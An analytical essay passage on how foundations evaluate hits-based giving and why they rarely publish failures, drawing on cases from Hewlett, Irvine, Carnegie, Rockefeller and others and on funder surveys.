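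Other adjustments raise the share of credit Hewlett needs. Coefficient Giving has historically been the largest single donor to the programs GiveWell recommends, and its funders might have found good charities without GiveWell. Leaving out half of the $3.5 billion would double the share needed to about 0.7%. Hewlett also spent its money years before most of the donations arrived, and interest at 5% a year for 12 years would raise the cost to about $21.5 million. With both adjustments, and *g* still at 1, Hewlett needs credit for about 1.2% of GiveWell's total.

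That still seems likely for an early grant to an organization whose survival was uncertain. So Karnofsky was probably right, unless another donor would quickly have replaced the grant or the charities GiveWell recommends are hardly better than the ones its donors would have chosen. But GiveWell received only about 4% of the $12 million. Its success can make the whole program worth funding without showing that the other $11.5 million achieved anything.

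### How each yardstick fails

A program judged against a fixed target can fail even if it contains one great success. GiveWell raised $516 million from individual donors in 2025, close to the bottom of its 2010 estimate of the market, without adjusting for inflation. That is 2.6% of Hewlett's $20 billion target, so Hewlett could have funded several organizations as successful as GiveWell and still missed it.

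Hewlett could also have reached the target without doing much good. In the *Money for Good* survey, donors who researched charities most often wanted to know how much of a charity's spending went to overhead, which is a poor measure of its results. If Hewlett had persuaded donors to move $20 billion to charities with low overheads, it might have called the program a success.

Judging a program by its best grant has the opposite fault. If Hewlett deserves credit for 1% of GiveWell's total and *g* is 1, the credit is worth $35 million, enough to cover this program and almost two more that achieve nothing. If it deserves 10%, the credit is $350 million, enough for 29 such programs. Nobody knows the true share, so a funder that chooses the figure afterward can excuse nearly any number of failures. A foundation that makes hundreds of grants will also usually have supported something that later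 became large, if only by luck. Several early donors may each believe that the organization would have closed without them and claim the whole success.

A funder who practices hits-based giving can guard against this by writing down, before making the grants, what would count as a hit. In 2008, for example, Hewlett could have written that it expected at least one grantee to be directing $50 million a year by 2020 from donors who had compared charities. It could also have said how it would calculate its share of the credit and who would check the result. The credit from all the hits would then have to cover the cost of the whole program, including the failed grants, and the funder could not use the same hit to justify another program.

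The funder should also record each grant's estimated chance of success. If each grant had a 10% chance, ten failures out of ten would prove little, but 30 independent grants would all fail only about 4% of the time. Thirty failures out of 30 would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the estimates were too high. The evidence is weaker if the grants depend on the same assumption, as many of Hewlett's did, because they can all fail together.

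Funders will sometimes need to change these statements as they learn. Brian Walsh of Liquidnet, which worked with Hewlett on the initiative, suggested in a comment on Karnofsky's post that Hewlett should perhaps have changed its benchmark openly. After the 2010 survey, for instance, it could have replaced the 10% goal with a plan to raise the 3% to 6%, and published the date of the change and the reason for it. Outsiders could then have seen that Hewlett lowered the target before it knew how the program would turn out.

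The deadline for a hit is harder to set. Most of the money GiveWell has directed came after Hewlett closed the program, so a test in 2014 would have missed most of GiveWell's success. But without a deadline, a funder can always claim that its hit is still to come. When a program closes, the funder could list the grantees that might still become hits and check them once more on a fixed date, perhaps ten years later. For a grantee that publishes its figures as GiveWell does, the check would take an afternoon.

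## What do published failure reports contain, and who learns from them?

In 2007 three large American foundations each published an account of work that had gone wrong. The Hewlett Foundation wrote about a neighborhood program, the James Irvine Foundation about after-school classes, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York (now the Andrew Carnegie Foundation) about a grant in Zimbabwe. The accounts are fairly candid about poor planning and management, but they contain little evidence on whether the underlying ideas could have worked. There is also very little evidence that other funders made different decisions after reading them.

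### Hewlett's neighborhood program

In 1996 Hewlett began the Neighborhood Improvement Initiative, a ten-year, $20 million effort to reduce poverty and develop local leaders in three communities near San Francisco: East Palo Alto, West Oakland and the Mayfair area of San Jose. Hewlett enlisted three community foundations (charities that raise and give money in one area) to manage it. They were to work with new and existing neighborhood organizations, which would keep the improvements going after Hewlett left.

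Residents were supposed to shape the work. In East Palo Alto, Hewlett gave three organizations $460,000 and six months to help residents write a plan, according to a local news story by Jennifer Kavanaugh. Residents could propose what they liked, but Hewlett would decide whether to approve the plan and pay $4.5 million over six years to carry it out in four neighborhoods.

In *Let's Stop Reinventing Potholes* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2007), Paul Brest and James Canales, then presidents of the Hewlett and Irvine foundations, described Hewlett's attempt to improve residents' lives in three communities. The West Oakland project soon collapsed because residents mistrusted outsiders, local leaders split into factions, and the leaders and funders disagreed about who should govern it. The other two communities gained organizations that still ran youth, education and public safety programs,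 but residents' lives improved far less than Hewlett had hoped.

Hewlett hired Prudence Brown and Leila Fiester, two experts on community development, to find out why. They interviewed about two dozen people inside and outside the foundation for *Hard Lessons about Philanthropy and Community Change*. As Brest and Canales summarize the lessons, nobody had clearly defined success at the start, and the people involved often couldn't discuss their disagreements productively. Evaluators had studied the process from the beginning but measured results only toward the end, when it was too late to change course.

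The late start also makes it hard to check the Hewlett Foundation's claim that the program did some good. The foundation said in its announcement of the report that the program had improved life in all three neighborhoods, but Brest and Canales claimed this only for East Palo Alto and Mayfair. Even there, conditions could have changed over ten years for other reasons, such as the technology boom and the slump that followed.

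Brest accepted that Hewlett, as the funder, had been responsible for keeping the program on track. The journalist Rick Cohen (2011), in *Foundations Embrace Failure*, thought Hewlett was still shifting some of the blame by suggesting that the communities weren't ready for its help. Brest mostly discussed how Hewlett managed the program. Cohen objected to foundations designing such programs for communities in the first place, and a foundation can apologize for its management without considering that objection.

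Brest said the lessons would matter for Hewlett's future grants in the Bay Area, but the announcement listed no specific changes. Hewlett was slow to apply the clearest lesson, which was to measure results early, and repeated the mistake in its programs on donors' choices and charities' management. The staff handbook's advice to plan evaluations from the start is the right remedy, though it is unclear how much the neighborhood report influenced it.

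### Irvine's after-school program

Irvine's report is more useful for understanding how a foundation can talk itself into a bad plan. In 1999 the foundation's board approved CORAL, the largest program in its history, which would run for eight years and cost about $60 million. CORAL was meant to raise the achievement of children in low-performing schools in five California cities. Irvine knew little about schools because its founding trust restricted its support for public bodies. It decided to pay community groups to run after-school programs instead.

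*Midcourse Corrections to a Major Initiative* (Gary Walker, 2007) reconstructed the decision from internal documents and interviews. In 1998, staff had told the board that research already supported this kind of program, so Irvine only had to show it could run it at scale. But the research was mostly correlational, and the children who attended such programs could have been more motivated to begin with. Some board members had doubts but were too polite to press them.

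A trial in Pasadena went badly. The local lead agency bought a former YMCA building, with Irvine's support, before consulting the other groups. Many participants hadn't realized that this agency would distribute the money. Irvine's staff concluded that the program needed more consultants and more planning time. They chose four more cities, and each of the five cities was to get $2 million a year for six years.

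In May 2003, after Irvine had spent over $30 million, outside evaluators gave most of the programs low ratings. Enrollment was far below the target, and the cost per child was more than twice what public funders would normally pay. Homework help was the only directly educational part, and it did little for children who couldn't read well.

Walker doubts that these findings alone would have forced a change. But Irvine's assets had also fallen 20% in a stock market decline, and it had new leaders who were less attached to the program. They hired Public/Private Ventures, a research organization, which recommended concentrating on reading and writing lessons for third- and fourth-graders who were behind. Irvine cut each city's grant to $1.2 million a year and refused to extend the deadline. Two years later, four of the five cities had made the change.

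Walker was president of Public/Private Ventures when it took on this work, and he admits to a bias in favor of the change. His account of the early mistakes is more trustworthy than his account of the change because it draws on minutes and memos, although a worse starting point also makes the later improvement look better. He found that the best sites hadn't needed extra time, which is good evidence against the staff's habit of asking for more. He also found that the staff running CORAL had controlled its evaluation, and Hewlett's program staff largely control evaluations today as well.

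When Walker wrote, early results suggested that the children who were furthest behind gained the most, and that children made more progress in better programs. Neither finding shows that the lessons worked. Children with very low scores tend to do better on a second test even without help, because some were unlucky on the first. The better programs may also have had children who were easier to teach. In Youth Today's *Is Reading Fundamental After School* (2008), Anne Stanton, Irvine's youth program director, drew the modest lesson that an after-school program needs a clear academic focus to improve academic results.

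### Carnegie's grant in Zimbabwe

Carnegie Corporation's *Looking Back at Zimbabwe* (2007) is about a single $200,000 grant, less than 1% of what Irvine spent. In October 1999 Carnegie gave the money to a commission drafting a new constitution, to pay for public education and outreach. President Robert Mugabe's government had set up the commission to take over a popular reform movement. Mugabe had appointed all 400 members, who included every member of parliament.

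Carnegie's program staff warned the trustees that voters might not trust a commission chosen by the president, and that six months was too short for the whole process. They recommended the grant anyway. They knew and respected Walter Kamba, who led the drafting, and other funders had already agreed to cover half of the commission's $10.8 million budget. Vartan Gregorian, Carnegie's president, was skeptical but felt strong pressure to join other foundations, including Ford and Kellogg.

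When several funders are each reassured by the others' decisions, their combined support may be little better evidence than one funder's judgment.

Voters rejected the constitution in February 2000, and Mugabe's government became more repressive. Carnegie later made payments depend on adequate progress and attached extra conditions to grants that worried it. But Karen Theroux, who wrote the report for Carnegie, ends by arguing that no grant could fix Zimbabwe while Mugabe was in power. That may be true, but the staff knew Mugabe was in power when they recommended the grant.

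How far the grant itself failed is also debatable. Carnegie paid for a public education campaign, and voters then rejected a draft that many people thought left the president too powerful. If the campaign helped voters understand the draft, it partly succeeded even though the reform failed. Theroux gives no evidence on whether the campaign changed anyone's vote.

### Making admissions routine

All three foundations published voluntarily and could choose which failure to write about. Carnegie's was small and seven years old. Hewlett's program began before Brest became president. Only Irvine's leader wrote about a program he had helped to launch, as Canales points out in his foreword. That program was also the foundation's largest.

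A regular exercise makes this kind of selection harder. By about 2010 Hewlett held an internal contest in which each department had to name one grant that fell short, explain what went wrong and share the lessons with colleagues. Michael Remaley wrote in *Foundations Fail at Failing* that more foundations should copy it. The contest made admitting a failure normal, because a department that admitted nothing would stand out. But a department could still pick a safe example, such as a small grant or one made by someone who had since left, and one grant per department isn't enough to show whether a whole strategy was wrong.

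In 2008, Engineers Without Borders Canada, an international development charity, began publishing a yearly failure report in which staff and volunteers briefly described their own mistakes. Publishing such a report is riskier for a charity than for a foundation, because a charity needs to keep its donors. The accounts usually concern one project or decision, so they are closer to Carnegie's report than to an evaluation of a program. It is unclear whether Hewlett's contest or the charity's yearly reports continue in 2026.

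Funders can make it safer for grantees to be honest about failure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Open Up About Failed Projects in Hopes Others Can Learn* reports that the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation gave one arts grantee, Streb, another $25,000 after its first attempt to reach teenagers failed.

### When a failure teaches something

In Philanthropy Roundtable's *Failure in Philanthropy*, Peter Frumkin, a public policy scholar, distinguishes constructive from unconstructive failures. A failure is constructive if the grantee carries out the program as planned and a good evaluation finds that it had no significant effect. It is unconstructive if nobody evaluates the program or the funder keeps the results private.

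Frumkin's example of a constructive failure is a Rockefeller Foundation program that ran from 1982 to 1988. Organizations in Atlanta, Providence, San Jose and Washington, DC offered minority single mothers job training, counseling and help with child care. The program enrolled 3,965 women. Evaluators randomly assigned applicants to a group that was offered these services or to a control group that could look for help elsewhere.

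After 30 months, three of the four sites had no significant effect on earnings or welfare dependence, and none had a lasting effect on the women's psychological wellbeing. Some women in the control group may have found training elsewhere, so the results show that three programs added little to what was already available, not that job training is useless. Another funder could use that finding directly.

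The fourth site did better, and the evaluators studied why. That result needed to be replicated before anyone copied the program widely, because even if none of the four programs had worked, there was about a 19% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant effect on a given outcome at the usual 5% threshold.

Frumkin contrasts this with a program that Oprah Winfrey announced in 1994 to help 100 families leave public housing and welfare. Winfrey promised $3 million to Hull House, a Chicago social service agency. By 1996 the program had spent $1.3 million and served seven families, of whom five finished and three moved out of public housing. That is $260,000 for each family that finished. The program closed, and nobody published an evaluation. Stopping with more than half the money unspent may have been a good decision, but other funders couldn't learn whether the idea was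 bad or the agency had spent too long choosing families.

None of the three reports from 2007 describes a constructive failure in Frumkin's sense. CORAL's cities didn't deliver the lessons that might have worked, Hewlett measured results too late, and Carnegie had no way to estimate its campaign's effect. Other funders can still use the reports to watch for common management mistakes, but each warning is an informed guess from a single case. Walker shows that CORAL's staff ignored warning signs in Pasadena, but to know whether such signs usually predict failure, a funder would also need to look at programs that started badly and then succeeded.

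Frumkin's standard is demanding and suits some programs better than others. For example, nobody can randomly assign countries to receive a new constitution. Judith Gueron (2008), a former president of MDRC, offers a looser version that fits more cases. She argues in *Failing Well* that the real failure is "not bothering to learn whether it works". By that test, Hewlett's neighborhood program failed mainly in its first years, when the foundation could have started measuring results but didn't.

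### Can admitting failure become a performance?

Cohen complains that most discussions of failure in philanthropy concern programs that did some good but less than their funders expected. That fairly describes how Hewlett presented its neighborhood program, but not the Carnegie report or Walker's account of CORAL's first four years. Cohen also thinks foundations should pay more attention to the people whose hopes they raise. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Make New Efforts to Discuss Failures* (2007), Brest told The New York Times that "the only thing at stake is our egos". That was true of Hewlett's decision to publish, but residents of West Oakland had more at stake in the program itself.

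The historian Benjamin Soskis objects in *Philanthropy's Preoccupation With Airing Failures Is a Mixed Blessing* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2017) that apologizing for one thing can be a way to avoid apologizing for another. In 2016, for example, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, admitted that the foundation had underestimated how much support schools would need with the Common Core, a set of shared academic standards, and had missed an early chance to involve teachers. Soskis points out that she criticized how the foundation promoted the standards but not the standards themselves.

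That diagnosis could be correct, since a good policy can fail because nobody prepared teachers for it. But it's also the most comfortable one for a funder that wants to continue, so it needs evidence. The foundation could have tested it by comparing places that prepared teachers well with places that didn't.

Soskis's other main example is Darren Walker, then president of the Ford Foundation, who apologized the same year for overlooking disabled people in Ford's work on inequality. Michael Edwards, a former Ford official, replied that Ford still wasn't challenging the economic system that Edwards blames for inequality. This seems unfair as a criticism of the apology, because Ford's leaders didn't share his view and so had nothing to confess on that point. The apology led to changes that outsiders could check, such as making Ford's headquarters fully accessible.

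Candor can improve a foundation's image. Remaley argues that openness about failure has improved Hewlett's reputation and influence. Irvine particularly needed a better image because it had faced public criticism over a former president's pay, according to Candid's *Public Crisis and Internal Struggle*. Still, the facts Irvine published were accurate and useful, which matters more than its motive for publishing them.

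A foundation's later actions are a better sign of whether it learned from a failure than the tone of its report. In 1998 the Northwest Area Foundation pledged $200 million to ten-year partnerships with particular communities. The consulting firm FSG gently introduces its retrospective, *Gaining Perspective*, as a mixture of "successful practices" and challenges. One of the people Cohen interviewed called the program "a $100 million disaster". But the foundation has since stopped designing and running its own programs and creating new local organizations. It now funds existing groups and considers the risks of every grant in advance. Cohen, who is hard on most foundations, credits it with real candor.

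Many published look-backs are not about failure. The East Bay Community Foundation's *ASCEND:BLO Look Back Report* (2026), about its program for Black-led organizations, includes praise for the foundation's "great courage" in starting the program. A foundation is entitled to celebrate its work, but other funders shouldn't mistake this for an evaluation.

### Do other funders use the reports?

The New York Times covered the 2007 reports, and Diana Sieger, who ran a community foundation in Michigan, welcomed them as a chance for funders to learn from each other, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations’ Candor Presents Learning Opportunity* (2007). A blogger in East Palo Alto summarized Hewlett's findings in EPA Today's *Making Community Improvements* (2007) and asked readers whether they agreed, but nobody commented.

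The best evidence that others used the Hewlett report is a briefing for health funders by the association Grantmakers In Health (2010), which cited it. The briefing warned funders planning neighborhood programs about turf battles, racial and class tensions, and personality conflicts.

That falls well short of showing that a funder changed a plan. MacArthur later paid outsiders to assess its big bets while they were running, as Walker had recommended for large programs, but it could easily have got the idea elsewhere. A researcher could learn more by asking funders that started neighborhood programs after 2007 whether they had read the Hewlett report before making their plans, and by checking their planning documents for signs of it. This would cost little compared with the programs themselves.

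Despite these reports, most funders still don't talk about what went wrong, according to Theresa Schieber's *Failure as a KPI* (2026), written for the consultancy Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors. Schieber suggests that funders publish the percentage of their initiatives that fail. That would be more informative than a few chosen stories, but funders could make the figure meaningless by setting easy targets, which may have happened with the 80% success rate in Hewlett's nuclear program.

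### What makes a report informative

Judging by these cases, a failure report is more likely to be useful to other funders if it:

- shows what staff knew when they made the decision, as Carnegie did by publishing their warnings to the trustees;
- compares the plan with the result in numbers, such as Irvine's enrollment and cost per child;
- gives evidence on whether the idea was wrong or the staff carried it out badly, as Rockefeller's evaluators could and Hewlett couldn't;
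- considers whether the foundation should have started the program at all, as well as how it managed or promoted it;
- discloses what the writer stands to gain, as Walker did; and
- lists changes that an outsider can check, as the Northwest Area Foundation did.

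## Why do foundations rarely admit failure?

Foundations gain little by admitting failure, and an admission can embarrass their staff, alarm their trustees and hurt their grantees. Many also don't know what has failed, because they learn about their programs mainly from grantees who hope for another grant. They can find out from an outside evaluation, and most of the best-known admissions followed one. Most large foundations commission evaluations, but few regularly publish the findings.

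### How rare admissions are

The most direct evidence comes from *Sharing What Matters* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2016), a report by the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP), a nonprofit that surveys foundations and their grantees. CEP checked the websites of 73 foundations. Almost all listed the foundation's goals, but only 5%, about four, gave any information about projects that had not succeeded.

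The same researchers surveyed 145 foundation chief executives, and 94% said openness was at least a medium priority. Yet fewer than a third called their own foundation very or extremely open about what hadn't worked, the lowest score for any topic. Grantees also rated foundations lowest on this.

In *Foundation Transparency*, Brock, Buteau and Gopal (2013) surveyed 138 leaders of charities that receive foundation grants, and 88% wanted foundations to be more open about what they had tried without success (51% "a lot more" and 37% "a little more"). These leaders belonged to a panel that had volunteered to answer questions about funders, so they may care about this more than most charity leaders. Asking for more information also takes little effort, and the survey doesn't show how many would use it.

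Foundations appear more open about failure when their own leaders describe them. *Understanding & Sharing What Works* (Buteau and Glickman, 2018) reports that nearly 60% of 119 chief executives said their foundation publicly shared at least some of what it knew about what wasn't working. A remark at a conference could count as sharing, and only 25% of the executives invited took part. Only 6% said they knew quite a bit about what wasn't working at other foundations with similar goals. If most foundations were publishing useful accounts of failure, that figure should be higher.

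More recent surveys are less specific. *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices 2020* (Beer, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) surveyed the most senior evaluation staff at 161 foundations in 2019. Only 6% of the foundations shared evaluation findings with the public very often, 25% never did, and foundations were no more likely to share findings externally than in 2015. By contrast, *Learning and Evaluation* (Grantmakers for Effective Organizations, 2025) reports that 96% of grantmakers evaluated their work at least occasionally in 2022–2024, up from 77% in the 2017 study, and that 85% shared findings with other grantmakers, up from 47% in 2011.

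The 85% may not mean much, because in the 2019 survey 85% of foundations also shared findings with other foundations at least rarely, but only 5% did so very often. Neither survey distinguishes between sharing bad findings and sharing good ones. Evaluation has clearly become more common, but there is no good evidence that foundations admit failure more often.

### Nobody punishes silence

An endowed foundation has no voters, shareholders or donors who could punish it for keeping quiet. Ashley Good, who advises organizations on learning from failure, says in Halais (2015), *Are development organizations failing to learn from failure?*, that the people a foreign aid project serves similarly can't put it out of business by going elsewhere.

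This explains why foundations can keep quiet about failure, but not why they would want to. A foundation that nobody can punish should also risk little by admitting failure. Some evidence supports this. Buteau and Glickman found that chief executives of independent foundations reported more openness about failure than those of community foundations, which have to keep attracting donors. One community foundation leader explained that people give "because they trust us", so foundations don't want to tell many people when they are "screwing up".

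Community foundations were also more likely to say they spent too little on learning what works, so they may have less to report. Still, the comparison suggests that making foundations answer to donors wouldn't necessarily make them more candid, and could make them more anxious to look successful.

### Bad news gets lost on the way up

Almost all foundations learn about their programs from site visits, grantees' final reports and grantees' stories. Grantees have a reason to make their work sound good, which is why Hewlett's evaluators doubted the official record that over 80% of its nuclear grants had met their targets. Brock and colleagues found that only 29% of charity leaders clearly understood how foundations used the information charities had to report, which gives the others good reason to leave out bad news.

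Program staff may then filter the news again. Joel Fleishman, a Duke University professor who has written a book about foundations, says in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Open Up About Failed Projects* (2013) that staff gloss over problems because they know many trustees don't want to hear about them.

The chief executives' answers fit this explanation. Almost two thirds told Buteau and Glickman that they understood very or extremely well what was working in their programs, but fewer than half said this about what wasn't working. The gap was much smaller for their foundations' internal operations (85% for what was working and 77% for what wasn't), which executives can observe for themselves.

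### Vague goals make failure hard to recognize

Buteau and colleagues suggest that some foundations have no failures to report because their goals are too unclear for anyone to tell whether they were met. Hewlett's neighborhood program, for example, began without a definition of success. When Hewlett set a specific goal of influencing 10% of Americans' donations, it could hardly avoid noticing that it was far from reaching it.

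Vague goals probably aren't the main reason foundations rarely admit failure, though. They should make success as hard to recognize as failure, yet chief executives feel much surer about their successes. A foundation with clear goals can also miss them and tell nobody.

### Staff and trustees defend their own choices

The people who decide whether to admit a failure often chose the strategy that failed. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *One Third of Foundation CEOs Are Reluctant to Disclose Failures, Report Says* (2018), 37% of chief executives in CEP's research hesitated to share failures and 34% felt pressure from their board to withhold them. These figures probably come from the study's 41 interviews. If so, they represent only about 15 and 14 people. But in Buteau and colleagues' larger survey, 25% similarly said a cautious board limited their foundation's openness.

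James Canales, who published Irvine's account of its after-school program, thinks trustees worry that outsiders will accuse the foundation of wasting money. Boards that trust their staff might worry less. In the Center for Effective Philanthropy's *Foundation Governance* (2026), the chief executives who felt best supported described boards that shared the foundation's mission or trusted its staff. But a trusting board may ask fewer awkward questions.

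A bad evaluation may do little formal damage to a program officer's career. In the survey by Beer and colleagues, 42% of evaluation leaders rated senior managers "poor" at considering evaluation results when assessing staff, and another 27% rated them "fair". Staff may face stronger pressure earlier, when they have to persuade managers and trustees to approve a strategy.

*How Shortcuts Cut Us Short* (Beer and Coffman, 2014) describes how foundation staff can become reluctant to reconsider a strategy. They may spend a year or more on research, consultations and a theory of change before they present it. By then they are attached to it and have rehearsed answers to every likely objection. If managers praise them for getting it approved without changes, they learn that changing their minds later will look like weakness.

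Beer and Coffman also describe five "cognitive traps", which are mental shortcuts that lead people to bad decisions without their noticing:

- *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and to demand stronger proof of anything unwelcome. Staff may pick out the few successes in a mediocre evaluation, then pick the best of those for the board.
- *Escalation of commitment* means continuing to invest because of what has already been spent, even when the future costs exceed the likely benefits.
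- *Availability bias* makes vivid examples seem typical. One moving site visit can outweigh a table of poor results.
- *Bounded awareness* means missing relevant information because attention is elsewhere, for instance on a narrow set of goals.
- *Groupthink* occurs when a team values harmony so much that its members stop challenging each other.

Escalation is especially likely when the people who made the original decision also decide whether to continue, and when they can blame disappointing results on unexpected outside events. Both conditions are common in foundations. A program officer is often responsible for the same strategy for years, and can nearly always blame an outside event such as an election or a recession.

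Beer and Coffman rely on general research about decision making and don't measure how often foundations fall into these traps, but their account is plausible. If it's right, someone in a trap sincerely believes the program is working, so a rule requiring them to publish failures won't help until somebody else examines the evidence.

### Publicity can hurt grantees

In the survey by Buteau and colleagues, 32% of chief executives said concern for grantees limited their openness. Some feared that revealing details of projects would put organizations at risk, and 19% thought grantees could lose support from other funders if a failure became known. Nell Edgington, a consultant to nonprofits, explains in *Getting More Transparent about Foundation Results* (2016) that foundations tend to invest in the same organizations as one another, so one funder's admission could scare off the rest.

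Reporting a failure can hurt a small charity, but foundations can often reduce that risk. Robert Gallucci, then MacArthur's president, suggested changing the names. That won't work in a small field where everyone recognizes the organization, but a foundation can still explain what was wrong with its own strategy. It could also let grantees comment on a draft, or wait to publish until they have found other funding.

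### Opponents and reporters can use an admission

In 2010 the press reported that several countries had misused millions of dollars from the Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and some donor governments reconsidered their contributions. As Halais recounts, GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky pointed out that the fund had disclosed the fraud itself. He had seen no evidence that other large charities could tell when their money had gone missing, so the fund may have suffered for checking more carefully than its peers.

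Fraud is more scandalous than a disappointing program, and the Global Fund depends on governments for money. An endowed foundation has less to lose by admitting failure, and the 2007 reports did no obvious harm to Hewlett, Irvine or Carnegie. But the political climate may matter. In the Conference Board's *Corporate Citizenship Survey 2025*, 68% of corporate giving managers said their nonprofit partners had changed their language to reduce political or legal scrutiny. Another 20% said partners had cut back on communicating their programs' aims and effects. The survey covers companies' impressions of charities and doesn't measure what foundations do, but foundations may well be cautious for the same reason.

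### Lack of time and readers

Foundation leaders most often cite a lack of resources. More than half told Buteau and Glickman that foundations lacked the time, expertise or money to share more of what they learned. One asked why a foundation should spend heavily on a report when it could put the money back into the program.

Lack of time is also a more comfortable excuse than fear. Foundations that cite it may simply give publishing a low priority, since large ones could easily pay for another writer. In *Benchmarking Foundation Evaluation Practices* (Buteau, Glickman and colleagues, 2016), 71% of respondents said their foundation invested too little in spreading evaluation findings.

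Some leaders doubted that anyone would read or use what they published, and there is very little evidence that the reports from 2007 changed another funder's decision. But three quarters of chief executives say evidence from other foundations at least somewhat informs their strategies, and they can use only the findings that foundations publish.

### When silence is justified

Some secrecy protects people. Jo Andrews, who directed a network of European human rights funders, warned that even publishing grantees' names can endanger them if their government opposes their work. One American foundation has no website, and its staff don't name it at meetings, because many grantees work in dangerous places. Its leader also finds that charities speak more honestly when they don't know how much money the foundation has, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Grant Makers Applaud Transparency,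 but Most Don’t Practice It, Study Says* (2016).

In the same article, John Tyler, general counsel of the Kauffman Foundation, complains that people too often treat transparency as "an end unto itself". He thinks each foundation should ask whether disclosure would help or harm its work. Hewlett's Fay Twersky replies that foundations have a moral duty to reveal more than the law requires because they get tax advantages.

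Tyler is right that openness has drawbacks, but his test is a weak safeguard if the staff who made the mistake also apply it. The good reasons for silence mostly concern names, places and politically sensitive work. A foundation usually can leave those details out and still admit that it set an impossible goal or ignored a warning.

Publication might also make evaluations less honest, because people may tell an evaluator less if they expect their criticism to be published. Edward Pauly of the Wallace Foundation, which has long published its evaluations, argues that public scrutiny improves them. A large foundation could test the effect of publication by choosing at random which evaluations it promises to publish, then comparing how critical the confidential drafts are in each group.

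### What usually comes before an admission

Each explanation implies that foundations will admit failure at a different time. If people at foundations mainly protect their own choices, admissions should come after a change of leaders. If they mainly lack information, admissions should come after outside evaluations. If they mainly fear harming grantees, admissions should come only when the grants are over or about to end.

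The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation spent over $1 billion in 30 years trying to improve care for people with chronic illnesses. It then hired an outside evaluator and in 2012 published a 78-page report that blamed unclear priorities and poor coordination. Jean Case, co-founder of the Case Foundation, wrote openly in 2010 about the problems of PlayPumps, a water project in Africa, after a television program had drawn attention to them.

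| Admission | New leaders since the work began? | Work finished or due to end? | Outside evaluation first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett, neighborhoods (2007) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irvine, after-school classes (2007) | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Carnegie, Zimbabwe (2007) | No | Yes | No |
| Gates, small high schools (2009) | No | No | Partly; the best study was unfinished |
| Case, PlayPumps (2010) | No | Unclear | A television report |
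| Robert Wood Johnson, chronic illness (2012) | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Hewlett, donors' choices (2014) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gates, teacher ratings (2017) | No | Yes | Yes |
| MacArthur, nuclear weapons (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Six of the nine admissions clearly followed an outside evaluation, which suggests that information matters, but it isn't enough on its own. In the 2019 survey by Beer and colleagues, 89% of foundations at least occasionally commissioned evaluations to judge a program's results, but very few regularly told the public what they found.

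The evidence that new leaders make foundations more likely to admit failure is weak. Four of the nine admissions, including Hewlett's in 2014, came after at least a partial change of leadership. But 30% of the foundations in the 2019 survey had changed chief executive in the previous three years. At that rate, about 60% would change chief executive during an eight-year program, so four out of nine is no more than we would expect by chance. New leaders may have more influence on whether a foundation ends a program than on whether it explains why.

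In three of the nine cases, the founders were still in charge. Nobody can fire Bill Gates for a failed schools program, so this fits the idea that other leaders stay quiet partly to protect their jobs. But founders also attract more press attention, which could make it harder for them to stay quiet.

Planned endings also explain little about why foundations admit failure, because nearly every program ends and most end without a public account of what went wrong. The main weakness of this test is that it includes only failures that foundations admitted. A researcher could run a better one by choosing, say, 50 large programs that closed between 2015 and 2020, recording which had new leaders, fixed end dates and outside evaluations, and checking what each foundation published.

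### Which remedies fit which causes

A promise to publish, made before anyone knows the results, is probably the best remedy for pressure from trustees and staff. It also lets outsiders notice when a foundation publishes nothing, which partly makes up for the lack of customers and voters to hold it accountable. The promise should name the document and the date, because a general policy isn't enough, as Hewlett's many unpublished evaluations show. The Robin Hood Foundation, which fights poverty in New York, went further in 2013, saying it would release all its evaluations by the end of that year.

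If bad news gets filtered on the way up, evaluators should report to someone other than the program's staff. Beer and colleagues found that evaluation staff worked in a separate unit at 42% of foundations in 2019, up from 34% in 2015, but the share of foundations where people with evaluation duties also made grants rose from 42% to 61%. Reporting to the chief executive is better than to the program officer, although a chief executive may be attached to the strategy too. For the largest programs, the evaluator could present the full findings directly to the board.

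Confidential surveys let grantees criticize a funder without risking their grants. The Packard Foundation's *2025 Grantee Perception Report* was its tenth since 2002, and the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) combines the answers so that Packard can't identify who gave them. In July 2026, the UK's Paul Hamlyn Foundation published its *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)*, which includes a summary of its own survey and the foundation's response. These surveys mostly cover how a foundation treats its grantees, so they can miss a failing strategy when grantees are treated well. Foundations could also ask grantees whether the strategy is likely to reach its goal.

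Clear targets make failure easier to see than vague goals do. Before making a grant, Robin Hood estimates how much the project should reduce poverty. A charity that falls short after a year gets another year and help to improve, and Robin Hood stops funding it if results are still too weak by the third year. This approach also gives charities more reason to hide failure, so the funder needs data that grantees don't control.

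Beer and Coffman instead advise foundations to plan less at the start and develop the strategy as they go. That would make staff less attached to the original plan, but it could also let them keep changing the goals. A foundation can get most of the benefit of both approaches by setting goals with deadlines and changing them openly.

To counter the cognitive traps, Beer and Coffman recommend bringing in people who didn't design the strategy, asking someone to argue against it, and comparing only future costs with future benefits. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Brest and Canales advised foundations to commit from the start to an outside review at the midpoint. Irvine had added one only after problems appeared, and it lost time and damaged its relationship with grantees as a result.

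Protecting foundations from hostile publicity is harder. Ashley Good created a website where charities could post their failures, hoping that others would learn from them, but too few dared to take part. Several large foundations could instead agree to publish their evaluations on the same day each year, which would make it harder for critics to single out the most honest one.

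## What has Coefficient Giving published about its own results?

Coefficient Giving has published candid accounts of slow decisions, one embarrassing grant, and how well its staff predict what grantees will do. It has published very little about which grants failed and why. A limited search up to December 2026 found no retrospective or outside evaluation of its AI program, though one may exist, and Coefficient may well have unpublished internal reviews. It published most of the documents below under its old name, Open Philanthropy.

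### What the grants database leaves out

Coefficient's database lists grants and links to pages that explain some of them. Staff write these pages when they make a grant, so the pages describe what staff hoped the grant would achieve but usually not what happened. For two of the largest early AI grants, to OpenAI and to a Georgetown University think tank, the recipient's staff reviewed the page before publication. This helps catch errors but makes criticism of the grantee less likely.

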